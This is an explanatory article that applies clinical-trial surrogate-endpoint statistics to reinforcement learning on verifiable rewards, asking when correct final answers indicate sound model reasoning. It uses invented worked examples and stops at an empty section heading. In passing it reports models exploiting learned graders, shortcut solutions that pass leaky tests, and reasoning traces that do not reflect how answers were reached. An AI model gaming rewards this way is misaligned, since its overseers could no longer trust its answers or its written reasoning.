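# When a correct final answer is a valid surrogate for sound reasoning

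## What an outcome reward measures and what a surrogate endpoint is

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, because that outcome is slow, expensive or hard to observe. The idea comes from clinical trials, where a regulator may approve a drug because it lowers blood pressure, without waiting years to count the strokes it prevents. Developers of large language models make a similar substitution when they train a model to reason. They reward it for a correct final answer, which a computer can check instantly, and hope that the reasoning behind the answer improves too. Clinical statisticians have tried since the late 1980s to determine when such a substitution is safe, and much of their work applies to language models with some adjustments.

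### Training on checked answers

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly published language models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes an attempt and receives a score, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward is verifiable when a fixed program computes it, for instance by comparing a number with an answer key. *Tulu 3* used this method for mathematics and instruction following, giving 10 points for a correct answer and none otherwise. A year later, *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed agents that had learned to do web research and operate graphical interfaces from rewards of this type.

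An outcome reward depends only on the final result. The alternative is a process reward, which scores "intermediate steps" (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give enough detail to follow one round of training. Their model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, received a question and wrote 16 separate solutions to it. Each consisted of a reasoning trace (the text before the final answer, also called a chain of thought) and then the answer in a set format. A program compared each answer with the known one and assigned a reward $r_i$. The next step converts the rewards into "advantages", which compare each solution with its siblings:

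$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and each earns 1 (leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting). The mean is 0.25, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the correct solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while a penalty for drifting far from a reference version of the model keeps the change gradual. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Guo and colleagues ran 10,400 such steps with 32 questions in each. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

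No part of this procedure examines the reasoning. The team deliberately based the reward only on the final answer, "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself", because they suspected that human ideas of good reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They also did not use learned graders for the reasoning tasks, because they had seen models find ways to exploit such graders.

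An outcome reward can favour unsound reasoning when the final answer is correct. Suppose a question asks for 16/64 in lowest terms. One solution divides both numbers by 16 and gets 1/4. Another strikes out the 6 in both numbers and also gets 1/4. The program compares each final answer with the answer key and returns the same reward, so the update favours both solutions equally. Striking out shared digits is nonsense as a method, since it also turns 12/24 into 1/4 when the correct answer is 1/2. The second solution is a false positive, meaning a correct final answer with unsound reasoning.

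*ContextRL* (2026) includes a similar real case, in which a model answered a multiple-choice question about pairs of magnets correctly after misreading the picture. The model described two south poles facing each other as a pair that attracts. An answer-only reward would have reinforced the whole solution, including the misreading.

The reward also doesn't distinguish between good and bad steps within a solution, because every step gets the same advantage. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used an automatic judge to grade the individual steps in 1,000 solutions by a small model. In the solutions with correct answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong and would have earned the same positive reward as the rest. In the solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct and would have received the penalty.

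False positives are more likely when a question has few possible answers. A coin toss picks the right one of two options half the time, but a bad argument seldom ends on exactly the right number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare on a standard set of mathematics problems but frequent when the model had to say which of two responses people preferred.

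### Blood pressure, strokes and the letters S, T and Z

In medicine, the outcome that finally matters is how a patient "feels, functions or survives", according to the standard definition that Weir and Taylor reproduce in *Informed decision‐making* (2022). Stroke is one such outcome. It is expensive to study because most people in a blood-pressure trial never have a stroke, with or without the drug, so a trial needs thousands of participants to show a difference. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) collected 18 trials that compared blood-pressure drugs with a placebo or no treatment and counted strokes. The largest enrolled 17,354 people and lasted five years on average.

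Blood pressure gives a result much sooner. In May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a new drug, baxdrostat, after a trial showed that it lowered blood pressure at 12 weeks (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Update*, 2026). The evidence review *Baxdrostat for uncontrolled and resistant hypertension* reports that the trial had 796 patients. Regulators accept the shortcut because of evidence from earlier trials. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* reprints, as a model, a trial report that cites a pooled analysis of 123 trials and 613,815 participants. In that analysis, strokes fell in proportion to the drop in systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading).

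Weir and Taylor use three letters for the parts of such a study, and the same letters fit model training.

| | In medicine | In model training |
|---|---|---|
| Z, the treatment | the drug, as against a placebo | a change of training recipe, such as adding RLVR, as against the old recipe |
| S, the surrogate endpoint | blood pressure | correctness of the final answer |
| T, the true endpoint | stroke | sound reasoning |
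| One observation | one patient | one solution |

Z takes the value 1 for the treatment under test and 0 for the comparison. It describes how someone produced the model, so it is the same for every solution from that model. This matters because validity is a claim about the effects of Z. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, call a surrogate valid when the treatment's effect on it reliably predicts the treatment's effect on the true endpoint. This requires more than a correlation between S and T. People with high blood pressure have more strokes, and solutions with correct answers probably contain better reasoning than solutions with wrong ones, but neither fact shows what happens to T when somebody sets out to change S. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) calls correlation across individuals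 necessary but not sufficient, and medical researchers have learned this from drugs that improved the surrogate and killed patients. The oldest formal test, the Prentice criterion, requires that Z provide no further information about T once S is known.

Model developers want a surrogate for much the same reason as drug companies. Checking a solution's reasoning takes experts, and experts disagree. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked physicists to find the first false step in model-written solutions to very hard physics questions. In a pilot with six annotators, pairs agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, 85.9% on whether the solution contained an error, and only 43.4% on which step was the first wrong step. In the main study, the team had the resources to get human labels for only 174 of the 237 solutions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's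 training used over five million graded solutions, at 512 per step, which is too many for physicists to read.

### What people may want beyond a correct answer

"Better reasoning" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for another.

Reasoning is sound when its written steps are valid and sufficient to establish the answer. A competent reader can check this from the text alone. This standard is a little stricter than the one Yeadon and colleagues used, because their annotators marked false claims but not omitted proofs.

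Reasoning is faithful when the written steps are the ones that led the model to its answer. A model might have memorized 16/64 = 1/4 from its training data and still write out a correct division by 16, which would make the trace sound but unfaithful. A trace that strikes out the sixes could be unsound but faithful, if that is how the model got its answer. Yeadon and colleagues point to work from 2023 showing that written chains of thought need not reflect the computations behind an answer. Finding out whether a trace is faithful takes experiments on the model, not just a closer reading of the text. Faithfulness matters especially to people who hope to supervise AI systems by reading their reasoning, because they would learn little from a trace that is sound but unfaithful.

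Another of the three goals is a method that works on new problems. Among two-digit fractions below one, striking out a shared digit gives the right result only for 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, apart from trivial cases such as 10/20. A model trained on only those four would get full reward with a useless rule. This is a shortcut, a way of reaching correct answers that bypasses the intended reasoning. Less contrived shortcuts occur in practice. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained to write programs together with machine-checkable proofs. By the end of training, its average reward was 0.752 on the training problems and 0.539 on problems held back from training, and the held-back score had been falling while the training score rose. By contrast, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports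 that a model trained on similar tasks also improved on three test suites not seen in training, one of them in an unfamiliar proof language. This goal is the easiest of the three to measure, because the same automatic check works on new problems. But a good score on new problems doesn't show that the other two goals have been met.

From here on T means soundness unless the text names one of the others.

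Sometimes nobody wants any of the three. A person who needs the factors of a large number can check proposed factors by multiplying them together, and needs nothing more. Correctness is then the true endpoint, not a surrogate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes this view of RLVR in general, holding that its only failure mode is a solution that passes the check without being correct. That is about right for someone who only uses finished programs, but anyone who also needs the argument has to count cases like the second solution to 16/64, which passes the check and gives the correct answer through unsound reasoning.

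The check is itself a stand-in for correctness, and not always a good one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks in which between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong program. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that failing a test is evidence that a program is wrong, while passing only means that the available tests found no fault. Using the reward to judge reasoning therefore takes two inferences, from passing the check to being correct and from being correct to being soundly reasoned. Better tests make only the first more reliable.

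Which measure is T and which is S depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows from the same clinical literature but reverses the roles, with the process as the surrogate and a later result as the outcome of interest. Yan and colleagues asked AI judges to score how well a coding agent had worked, then tested whether the score predicted if the software test the agent wrote would detect a particular bug and stop failing after the repair. Scores from four smaller judges added nothing measurable to what the visible result and the cost already predicted, and scores from a larger judge added a little.

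### Two ways in which models differ from patients

A medical surrogate usually lies between the treatment and the outcome. A drug (Z) lowers blood pressure (S), which reduces damage to the arteries and so prevents strokes (T), giving the chain Z → S → T. DeMets and colleagues say such intermediate measures attempt to capture the causal pathway from disease to outcome. The strictest version of this idea, which *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) attributes to the statistician Steffen Lauritzen, requires that the treatment affect the outcome only through the surrogate. There are exceptions, because some biomarkers are more or less the disease itself, as the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group notes. One example is the hepatitis C virus, whose lasting absence after treatment doctors regard as a cure.

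An answer comes after the reasoning for which it is a surrogate, so within a single solution, a correct answer cannot make the earlier steps sound. Developers hope for the path Z → T → S, in which training improves the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer. But training can also affect S without going through T, through memorised answers, lucky guesses and errors that cancel. Fever is a closer medical parallel than blood pressure. It results from an infection and is a fair sign of one, but a drug that lowers the temperature may not treat the infection.

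In RLVR, the scores on one batch of solutions change the model that writes the next batch, so answers influence reasoning one update later. If sound solutions reach correct answers more often than unsound ones, this selection should favour soundness. The influence is indirect, though, and depends on which solutions the model happens to produce. If the written steps are unfaithful, meaning they did not produce the answer, selecting on answers may have little effect on them.

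The other difference is that training optimises the surrogate directly. In a drug trial, chemists settle on the molecule before any patient is measured. Companies do choose among candidate drugs partly by their effect on surrogates, but this optimisation is slow and coarse. In RLVR, S is used in every one of thousands of updates. Training rewards any route the model takes to a correct answer, so if an unsound route succeeds more reliably than a sound one, the model will come to use it more often. Training therefore replaces the population of solutions on which any earlier correlation between S and T was measured.

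*Deep Reinforcement Learning* offers a practical rule that a reward may have flaws as long as training that raises it also makes the model better at the real task. This is nearly the definition of a valid surrogate given by DeMets and colleagues, with training in place of the drug. *Tulu 3* shows that this condition can fail. As the penalty for moving away from its starting point was relaxed, the model drifted further, and in most runs its average score over a broad set of benchmarks fell.

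Heavy optimisation doesn't always widen the gap. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* followed a model through training on programming tasks whose tests were known to accept some wrong programs. The amount of wrong code that earned reward stayed flat, and the model still improved. A stricter set of tests could count the wrong programs in that experiment, but someone has to read the reasoning behind a right answer to find out whether it is unsound.

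## Tests of a surrogate within a single trial

Suppose researchers have measured both S and T for every patient in one trial, or for every solution from two versions of a model, and want to use these data to decide whether they can measure S alone next time. The biostatistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal answer, and later methods either refine it or try to avoid its weaknesses.

### Prentice's definition and criteria

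A trial usually tests a null hypothesis, the assumption that the treatment has no effect. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, called S a surrogate for T when a test of "no effect on S" is also a valid test of "no effect on T". Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write the definition as

$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T)$$

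where $f$ is a probability distribution and the vertical bar means "given". In words, the treatment leaves S unchanged if and only if it leaves T unchanged.

Because Z appears on both sides, a surrogate is valid only for a particular comparison of treatments. Prentice thought blood pressure might be a surrogate for coronary heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol-lowering drugs. Answer correctness could likewise be a good surrogate for comparing two training recipes and a bad one for comparing two others.

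One trial provides only one instance of the definition, so Prentice derived criteria that researchers can check in more detail. Two of them do most of the work:

$$f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$$

The equation on the left is the Prentice criterion, that Z provides no further information about T once S is known. The condition on the right requires S to carry some information about T. Buyse and Molenberghs list two further criteria, that the treatment affects S and that it affects T.

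The algebra is short when both endpoints have only two values, as they do here (right or wrong, sound or unsound). Let $a_z$ be accuracy under recipe $z$. Let $p_1$ be the share of right answers with sound reasoning and $p_0$ the share of wrong answers with sound reasoning. If both shares are the same under the two recipes, then

$$P(T=1 \mid Z=z) = p_1 a_z + p_0(1-a_z) = p_0 + (p_1 - p_0)\,a_z$$

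and subtracting the old recipe from the new one gives

$$\Delta T = (p_1 - p_0)\,\Delta S$$

If $p_1$ and $p_0$ differ, the change in accuracy is zero exactly when the change in soundness is, so a surrogate that meets the criteria also meets the definition. If sound reasoning is more common behind right answers than behind wrong ones, the criteria also guarantee that soundness rises in proportion to accuracy, which is more than the definition requires.

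With three or more values of S, the guarantee can fail. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an example with 500 patients in each group, in which T occurs in 20% of patients at the lowest level of S, 50% at the middle level and 80% at the highest, with or without the treatment. The treatment moves 100 patients from the middle level to the lowest and 100 from the middle to the highest. This changes the distribution of S, but T still occurs in 56% of each group because the gains and losses cancel. Prentice added a condition that rules out such cancellation. A reward with partial credit would need that condition, unlike a right-or-wrong reward.

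The criteria are sufficient for the definition to hold, but they aren't necessary. Buyse and Molenberghs call them "necessary and sufficient" for binary surrogates, and MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, also describe criteria and definition as equivalent in the binary case. But the derivation by Buyse and Molenberghs assumes the Prentice criterion at the key steps, so it only shows sufficiency. Any recipe that changes both accuracy and soundness fits the definition automatically, because both null hypotheses are then false, even if accuracy went up and soundness went down. Since the definition ignores the direction of an effect, a developer who wants to know if reasoning improved needs the criterion.

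### A thousand problems under two training recipes

For model training, the Prentice criterion requires two recipes to match in the share of correct answers that rest on sound reasoning and in the share of wrong answers that do. In an invented example, a model trained with an old recipe and one trained with a new recipe attempt the same 1,000 problems.

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
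| Right answers | 500 | 700 |
| Right answers with sound reasoning | 450 (90%) | 420 (60%) |
| Wrong answers | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong answers with sound reasoning until a late slip | 25 (5%) | 15 (5%) |
| Accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Soundness over all problems | 47.5% | 43.5% |

Accuracy rises by 20 points, but soundness falls to 43.5%. If the shares of sound solutions among right and wrong answers had not changed, 90% of the 700 right answers and 5% of the 300 wrong ones would be sound, for a total of 645 solutions, or 64.5%. The extra right answers would have added 17 points of soundness, but the drop from 90% to 60% among right answers takes away 21. That share could have fallen to about 66% without lowering overall soundness below its old level.

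A team that tracked only accuracy would favor the new recipe. So would a team that checked whether right answers still have better reasoning than wrong ones, because under the new recipe 60% of right answers have sound reasoning, compared with 5% of wrong ones. This is an example of the surrogate paradox, and a team can detect it only by comparing the shares of sound reasoning between recipes.

The row for late slips counts the reasoning behind a wrong answer as sound if the only fault comes at the very end, such as a miscopied result. On a stricter reading, a wrong answer never has fully sound reasoning, because valid steps cannot establish a wrong answer. The share of wrong answers with sound reasoning is then zero under every recipe, so that half of the criterion holds automatically, and only the share of false positives among the correct answers needs to be checked.

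Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet his standard, because a surrogate must have "precisely the same relationship to the true endpoint" under each treatment. He pointed to the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which participants who received the intervention differed from the others in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but deaths from coronary heart disease didn't differ as expected. Prentice suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to have an effect and may never offset the earlier damage. If so, two people with the same blood pressure today can have different risks depending on how they reached it, just as two correct answers can differ in the soundness of the reasoning that produced them.

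Researchers can sometimes repair a surrogate by redefining it. Prentice discussed using "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in screening trials. The category has to be broad enough that women outside it have almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that the risk for women in it doesn't depend on whether they had been screened. These requirements tend to conflict, and the right cut-off depends partly on biology. A developer might similarly replace "right answer" with "right answer to this problem and to three variants with different numbers", hoping that fewer unsound solutions pass under either recipe.

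### The proportion of the effect that S explains

The Prentice criterion is awkward to test because it requires that there be no difference between the shares. A significant difference counts against the surrogate, but failing to find one may only mean that the trial was small. MacCormick and colleagues write that the criteria can never validate a good surrogate, only invalidate a poor one.

Buyse and Molenberghs analysed a trial of the drug interferon-α in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The true endpoint T was the loss of at least three lines on an eye chart after one year, and the surrogate S was the loss of at least two lines after six months. The drug turned out to make vision worse. Among patients who had the early loss, 79% of the placebo group and 81% of the drug group went on to the later loss. Among those without the early loss, the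 figures were 14% and 22.5%. After adjustment for S, the drug's remaining effect on T was not statistically significant, so the data are consistent with the criterion, but they are also consistent with a surrogate that misses much of the effect.

Sample size matters just as much for models. By the usual formula, with a 5% significance level and 80% power, a team would need to grade about 30 correct solutions from each recipe to detect a fall from 90% to 60% in the share with sound reasoning. Detecting a fall to only 85% would take nearly 700 from each, far more than the 174 solutions that Yeadon and colleagues could get labelled.

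Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed to estimate how much of the effect passes the test, in place of a yes-or-no verdict. Let $\beta$ be the treatment's effect on T and $\beta_S$ the effect that remains after adjustment for S. The proportion explained is

$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

If the Prentice criterion holds, $\beta_S$ is zero and PE is 1. Freedman and colleagues suggested accepting a surrogate when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for PE is above a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

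They tried it on a trial in which 3,806 men with high cholesterol took either the drug cholestyramine or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. In the placebo group, 8.8% had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease, compared with 6.9% in the drug group. The drug's effect on the log odds was −0.261, and it shrank to −0.131 after adjustment for cholesterol level at one year. Cholesterol therefore explained about half of the effect, but the confidence interval for that proportion ran from 7% to 591%.

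The interval is so wide because PE divides by $\beta$, which trials seldom measure precisely. Freedman and colleagues calculated the chance of showing that a surrogate explained at least half of the treatment effect when it actually explained all of it. The chance was at most 39% when the treatment effect was twice its standard error, and at most 92% when it was four times its standard error. Buyse and Molenberghs observe that a surrogate would be unnecessary if the effect on T were known that precisely.

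PE is also not a true proportion, because it can fall below 0 or exceed 1. In the 1,000-problem example, one simple way to adjust for accuracy is to hold it at the old 50% and apply the new shares. Soundness would then be 32.5%, a drop of 15 points, while the actual drop is 4 points, so PE is 1 − 15/4 = −2.75. Freedman and colleagues' procedure guards against part of this problem by first testing whether the treatment's effect on T differs between levels of S. Here the effect is −30 points among right answers and zero among wrong ones, so the test would have ruled out answer correctness as a surrogate before anyone calculated PE.

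More data would not solve another problem, which Buyse and Molenberghs found by working out PE for endpoints that follow a normal distribution. With both endpoints in standardised units,

$$PE = \rho\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the treatment's effect on S and $\rho$ is the correlation between S and T within each treatment group. Suppose $\rho$ is only 0.5 and the treatment moves S twice as far as it moves T. PE is then exactly 1, even though S leaves three quarters of the variation in T between patients unexplained. A single number mixes up how well S predicts T for individuals with how the two treatment effects compare.

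Buyse and Molenberghs recommended reporting the two parts separately, as the correlation $\rho$ and the "relative effect" $\beta/\alpha$. A developer would need the relative effect to convert a gain in accuracy into an expected gain in soundness. In the 1,000-problem example it is −4/20, or −0.2. But one trial gives only one such ratio and doesn't show whether the next treatment will have a similar one. For this reason, Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, regard single-trial methods as insufficient and look for a trial-level association across many trials.

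### The same problem under both recipes

A further weakness of the Prentice criterion is that it compares treated and untreated patients with the same value of S, who may differ in other ways. Randomisation made the whole groups alike, but treatment then influenced which patients had which value of S. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the treatment with differences between the patients, as Gilbert and Hudgens explain in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*. Similarly, the 700 problems that the new model gets right may well include harder ones than the 500 that the old model gets right. The share of correct answers reached by sound reasoning could then fall even if the new model reasons about the easier problems just as the old one did.

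The statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a way around this in 2002. Each patient has two potential values of the surrogate, $S(0)$ without the treatment and $S(1)$ with it, and likewise $T(0)$ and $T(1)$. Frangakis and Rubin sorted patients by the pair $(S(0), S(1))$ into groups called principal strata. A patient's pair is the same whichever treatment the patient gets, so a comparison within a stratum is a comparison of like with like. S is a principal surrogate if the treatment has no effect on T in any stratum where it has no effect on S:

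$$P\big(T(1)=1 \mid S(0)=S(1)=s\big) = P\big(T(0)=1 \mid S(0)=S(1)=s\big) \quad\text{for every } s$$

This property is known as causal necessity. An effect on S is necessary for an effect on T.

The totals in the 1,000-problem example aren't enough to determine whether causal necessity holds. The next table shows two ways the individual problems could produce those totals. In one, the model's reasoning gets worse on problems it could already solve, while in the other, the model learns shortcuts for problems it couldn't solve before. The arrows run from the old recipe to the new one.

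| Answer | Decay: problems | Decay: sound solutions | Shortcuts: problems | Shortcuts: sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right → right | 500 | 450 → 300 | 450 | 420 → 420 |
| wrong → right | 200 | 10 → 120 | 250 | 15 → 0 |
| right → wrong | 0 | none | 50 | 30 → 5 |
| wrong → wrong | 300 | 15 → 15 | 250 | 10 → 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 475 → 435 | 1,000 | 475 → 435 |

Causal necessity fails under decay, because the model gets the same 500 problems right as before but reasons soundly on only 300 of them, down from 450. It holds under shortcuts, because soundness changes only on problems where correctness changes. Answer correctness is therefore a principal surrogate under shortcuts, even though all 250 newly right answers have unsound reasoning and overall soundness falls while accuracy rises.

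Causal necessity alone is therefore too weak to justify training on answers. Gilbert and Hudgens add a second condition, causal sufficiency, which in its one-sided form requires T to improve wherever S improves by enough. The shortcut case fails this condition because soundness drops from 15 to 0 on the problems that go from wrong to right. The decay case passes because soundness rises from 10 to 120. A developer would want to test both conditions, because they detect different kinds of damage. Even together they are not conclusive. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* cites counterexamples from Pearl and Bareinboim, including a principal surrogate that is useless for prediction and a good predictor that is not a principal surrogate.

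The obstacle in medicine is that a patient takes either the drug or the placebo, so, as Weir and Taylor note, one of the two potential outcomes remains unseen. *Hard, harder, hardest* calls it trivial to estimate the treatment's effect within a stratum, but researchers first have to work out which stratum each patient belongs to. Gilbert and Hudgens found a partial solution for trials of HIV vaccines. People who get the placebo have almost no immune response to HIV, so $S(0)$ is practically the same for everyone. To estimate $S(1)$ in the placebo group, the researchers use a measurement taken before vaccination to predict how strongly each person would have responded to the vaccine. This works only if the measurement provides no further information about the risk of infection once the response is known, which the trial data alone can't confirm.

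Principal surrogacy is much easier to test on models than on patients because a developer can observe both outcomes. The developer can give the same problem to the old and new checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, and neither run affects the other. To test causal necessity, the developer collects the problems that both checkpoints get right and asks graders, who don't know which checkpoint wrote which solution, whether the reasoning is sound. Problems that both get wrong need the same check if reasoning with a late slip can count as sound.

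One remaining difficulty is that models usually generate text partly at random. A checkpoint can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single pair of attempts sorts the problems partly by luck. It helps to run each checkpoint many times and compare problems that have the same success rate under both. Also, each checkpoint comes from a single training run, and another run of the same recipe would produce a somewhat different model, so a conclusion about the recipes requires several runs of each. People still have to read two solutions for every problem.

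### Reasoning comes before the answer

Medical writers often explain the Prentice criterion as mediation, the chain Z → S → T. Bujkiewicz and colleagues, for instance, say it requires S to fully mediate the treatment's effect on T. The criterion holds if the treatment affects T only through S and nothing else affects both S and T.

This reading can't apply here, because the answer comes after the reasoning. The name "proportion explained" also loses its meaning, although one can still compute the number.

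But Prentice's definition does not require mediation. His formulas describe how often S and T occur together under each treatment, without assuming which comes first, and he noted that a later response could serve as a surrogate for an earlier one that is hard to measure. MacCormick and colleagues make the same point about using the retina, which doctors can photograph, as a guide to the brain, which they can't easily see. Cerebral malaria may affect both, so the retina could be informative even though nobody thinks that damage to it causes the damage to the brain.

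The Prentice criterion can fail even when training works just as developers hope, by improving the reasoning and nothing else. In the 1,000-problem example, sound reasoning under the old recipe led to the right answer 95% of the time (450 of 475), and unsound reasoning did so 10% of the time (50 of 525). If those rates stay fixed and a better recipe raises soundness from 47.5% to 70%, accuracy rises to about 69%. The sound share then rises from 90% to 96% among right answers and from 5% to 12% among wrong ones. The criterion requires both shares to stay the same, so it fails. The same effect occurs in diagnostic tests, where a positive result is more trustworthy when the disease is more common.

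In fact the criterion has to fail whenever training improves reasoning in this way, unless right answers and sound reasoning coincide exactly. Prentice's definition still holds, because accuracy changes if and only if soundness does:

$$\Delta S = (q_1 - q_0)\,\Delta T$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the rates at which sound and unsound reasoning lead to right answers. Stable shares would have predicted a soundness of about 64% in this case, a harmless underestimate of the true 70%. Causal necessity can also fail harmlessly, if a model used to guess the answer to a problem and now works it out. A failure of either criterion is therefore a warning sign if the sound share among right answers has fallen, but good news if it has risen.

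The reversed order also suggests a more natural condition for this kind of surrogate, that $q_1$ and $q_0$ stay the same from one recipe to the next. In the original example, $q_1$ rose only from 95% to 97%, but $q_0$ rose from 10% to 50%, so the new recipe made unsound reasoning about five times as likely to end in a right answer.

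## Predicting effects across trials, and why a good correlate can mislead

A single trial can't show whether the next treatment will follow the same pattern, but a collection of many trials can show whether larger effects on S go with larger effects on T. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) built a method on this idea in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*. Statisticians call it the meta-analytic approach because a meta-analysis combines results from separate trials.

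### Two kinds of R-squared

The method has two stages. In the first, each patient $j$ in trial $i$ has a surrogate value and a true outcome, which depend on the trial, the treatment and everything else about the patient:

$$S_{ij} = \mu_i + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij} \qquad\qquad T_{ij} = \nu_i + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \eta_{ij}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the treatment's effect on S in that trial and $\beta_i$ is its effect on T. The individual-level R-squared is the squared correlation between $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$. It measures how well S predicts T among patients in the same trial and on the same treatment.

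In the second stage, each trial becomes one data point $(\alpha_i, \beta_i)$, and the analyst fits a line through the points. The trial-level R-squared is the share of the variation in $\beta_i$ that the line explains:

$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\alpha_i,\beta_i)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(\beta_i)}$$

A fuller version, in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), also uses each trial's baseline level of S to predict $\beta_i$.

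The two kinds of association can differ greatly. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses women who receive drugs before breast cancer surgery. In some of them, the drugs leave no detectable invasive tumour by the time of surgery. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, these women later had relapses and similar events at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet the trial-level R-squared was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.25, so a drug's effect on the tumour response barely predicted its effect on relapse. The trials compared very different treatments, which may partly explain this result. In eight trials of a narrower group of drugs for one type of early breast cancer, the time patients lived without the disease was a much better surrogate for overall survival, with a trial-level R-squared of 0.85.

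A high trial-level R-squared can also fall over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies had a trial-level R-squared of 0.98 as a surrogate for survival across ten trials, but a later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46. Buyse, Saad and colleagues point out that doctors had gained more effective drugs to give once the tumour started growing again, which changed survival after the surrogate had been measured. Something similar could happen in model development if a team responds to a disappointing accuracy score with another round of training. The effect of the original training recipe on the finished model's reasoning would then depend partly on what the team did after seeing the score.

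### Five changes to a training recipe

For language models, a "trial" is one comparison between an old recipe and a new one. Suppose a team has tried five changes to its recipe and measured accuracy and soundness each time. The numbers below are invented.

| Change | Accuracy gain (points) | Soundness change (points) | Soundness change on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +1 | −0.2 |
| B | 4 | −1 | +1.1 |
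| C | 6 | +4 | +2.4 |
| D | 8 | +2 | +3.7 |
| E | 10 | +6 | +5.0 |

The fitted line has a slope of 0.65, so each extra point of accuracy goes with about two thirds of a point of soundness. The trial-level R-squared is 0.58. This looks like decent evidence for using accuracy as a surrogate, and the team might wonder how large an accuracy gain has to be before it can skip the expensive grading of reasoning.

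Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed a measure for this purpose in 2006, the surrogate threshold effect. It is the smallest effect on S for which the 95% prediction interval for the effect on T lies wholly above zero. A prediction interval is wider than a confidence interval for the line, because it also allows for the scatter of individual trials. For an accuracy gain of $x$ points it is

$$-1.5 + 0.65x \;\pm\; 3.18 \times 2.02 \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{5} + \frac{(x-6)^2}{40}}$$

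Here 2.02 is the estimated scatter around the line, in points, and 3.18 is the multiplier for a 95% interval with only five data points.

For a gain of 10 points, the line predicts a soundness gain of 5.0, with an interval from −3.2 to 13.2. For a gain of 20 points, it predicts 11.5, with an interval from −4.4 to 27.4. The lower end of the interval peaks at −3.0, at a gain of about 12 points, and then falls. No accuracy gain is large enough to meet the standard, so these five trials have no surrogate threshold effect. This is because the data barely determine the slope, whose 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 1.7. Errors in the slope affect predictions more the further they are from the observed gains.

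If the team instead had 20 changes, with each row of the table occurring four times, the slope and the R-squared would stay the same, but the threshold would now exist, at about 7.8 points. An R-squared reported without the number of trials is therefore a poor guide to whether the surrogate is usable.

### Schultzberg's version for language-model products

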